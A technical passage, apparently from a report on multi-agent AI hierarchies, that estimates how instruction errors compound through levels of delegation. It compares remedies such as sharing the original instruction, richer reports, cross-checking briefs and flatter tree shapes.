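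New evidence helped a lot when the model needed it. A lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about fictional entities, but access to Wikipedia slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions, to 87.2%.

### Giving every agent the original text

A designer could change the hierarchy of 125 workers in several ways. The estimates below are inferences from the model and have not been checked on real agents. They assume that briefs are wrong 10% of the time unless stated otherwise.

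If every agent reads the original instruction, errors no longer build up from level to level. Suppose that an agent takes the instruction directly from the original with probability r, without error, and otherwise copies its brief. The reliability at each level is then

r + (1 − r)λ times the reliability one level up.

If each worker has a 50% chance of reading the original (r = 0.5), a worker three levels down is right 92% of the time, compared with 76% without access to it, and accuracy stays near 92% at greater depths. With r = 0.1, accuracy is 80% at three levels and approaches about 68% as depth grows, instead of falling to 50%.

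The original has to be readable on its own. If it is ambiguous, agents running the same model may all misread it in the same way, and voting among them won't reveal the error. But that error occurs only once, whereas a chain of briefs can add a new one at every level. Repeating the original need not take many tokens. A 200-token list of constraints, sent word for word to all 155 agents below the top one, takes 31,000 tokens in total. A full conversation history would take far more and could make the constraints harder to notice.

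The relay experiments of Ao and colleagues are consistent with this remedy, because the agents that failed could not see the question. The experiments did not test the remedy, however, because no relay gave the question back to the later agents.

### Richer reports

A node could report a probability instead of a one-bit verdict. This matters near the threshold, but in a shallow tree with symmetric errors it adds almost nothing. At a flip probability of 0.1, no method can be right more than 99.1% of the time, because the top agent's briefs to its five children may already be wrong. Recursive majority, which uses one-bit verdicts, reaches 98.9%. At 0.25, with two levels of five, the exact Bayesian rule is right 83.8% of the time and recursive majority 83.5%.

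Reducing errors in the reports helps more than adding detail. With 10% errors in both directions, the top verdict is right 92.5% of the time. Halving the errors in the reports raises this to 96.8%. Liu and colleagues model longer messages as reducing errors but taking up more of the reader's context window, so fewer reports fit. They prove that, for a given number of reports per node, the best message length never falls as the budget grows, as long as the tree is far from saturation.

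Extra detail does help a lot when it tells the parent that an instruction was lost. A brief that flips the bit 10% of the time is equivalent to one that loses it 20% of the time and leaves the child to guess at random. If children instead report that they were not told, the top agent has to guess only when every line from it to the bottom level is broken. With five children per agent and three levels, this happens about 0.03% of the time, so the verdict is right 99.98% of the time instead of 98.9%. A child that notices a missing instruction can also ask for it before acting. This works only when the error is an omission the child can notice, because an agent that confidently misreads its brief has no reason to report anything.

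Ao and colleagues compared passing on probabilities with passing on prose in relays of three agents, using 50 questions. Relays that passed on a probability for each of the four options were right 75.2% of the time, and relays that passed on prose were right 58.1%. The first agent's task also differed, since it had to estimate the answer in the probability relay and refrain from answering in the prose relay.

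### Cross-checking on the way down

Reports sent up the tree come too late for a worker who has already acted on the wrong bit. A check on the way down can prevent this. Suppose the top agent writes three separate briefs for each child, and every lower agent reads briefs from three agents in the level above and follows the majority. The recursion for three parents gives a reliability of 0.944 after one level, 0.917 after two and about 0.90 after three. A worker then receives the correct bit about 95% of the time, and the expected number of workers with the wrong instruction falls from 30 to 6. In a wide enough network, the same rule would carry the bit to any depth for flip probabilities below 1/6.

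The cost is three times as many briefs to write and read, and the gain relies on parents that err independently.

A version that takes less work is to have the child restate its instruction so the parent can check it against the intended meaning. If the parent catches nine out of ten misreadings and sends a new brief each time, the error rate per handoff falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and a worker three levels down is right almost 97% of the time. This works because the parent has information that the child lacks. Ao and colleagues draw the same distinction for checks at the end of a process. A critic who only rereads the final state cannot improve on the best decision the state already allowed, but an executable test or an outside validator can.

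A mistaken parent will approve a restatement that repeats its mistake. Restating therefore removes errors that arise in writing and reading briefs but not those inherited from higher up, so the error still grows slowly with depth.

### Wider and shallower trees

With fewer levels, each brief passes through fewer noisy steps on its way to a worker, and reports are compressed fewer times on the way back. The table compares three ways to organise about 125 workers when briefs and reports both err 10% of the time. The last column applies the shared-failure model of Liu and colleagues with ρ = 0.2.

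| Shape | Reports each node reads | A worker is right | Top verdict, independent errors | Top verdict, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of 5 | 5 | 75.6% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Two levels of 11 (121 workers) | 11 | 82.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| One level of 125 | 125 | 90.0% | Over 99.9% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement in the verdict comes from going from three levels to two. With shared failures, going from two levels to one adds less than two points and requires one agent to read all 125 reports. At 2,000 tokens each, those reports take 250,000 tokens, which is more than the context window in the earlier example can hold. With two levels, an agent reads 11 reports, which take 22,000 tokens.

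These figures assume that each brief is equally reliable no matter how many briefs one agent writes. That is doubtful, since an agent with 125 children is likely to give them all the same template. Any error in the template would then reach every child, which would limit the verdict's accuracy to 90%. A three-level tree with five children per agent and independent errors is more accurate than that.
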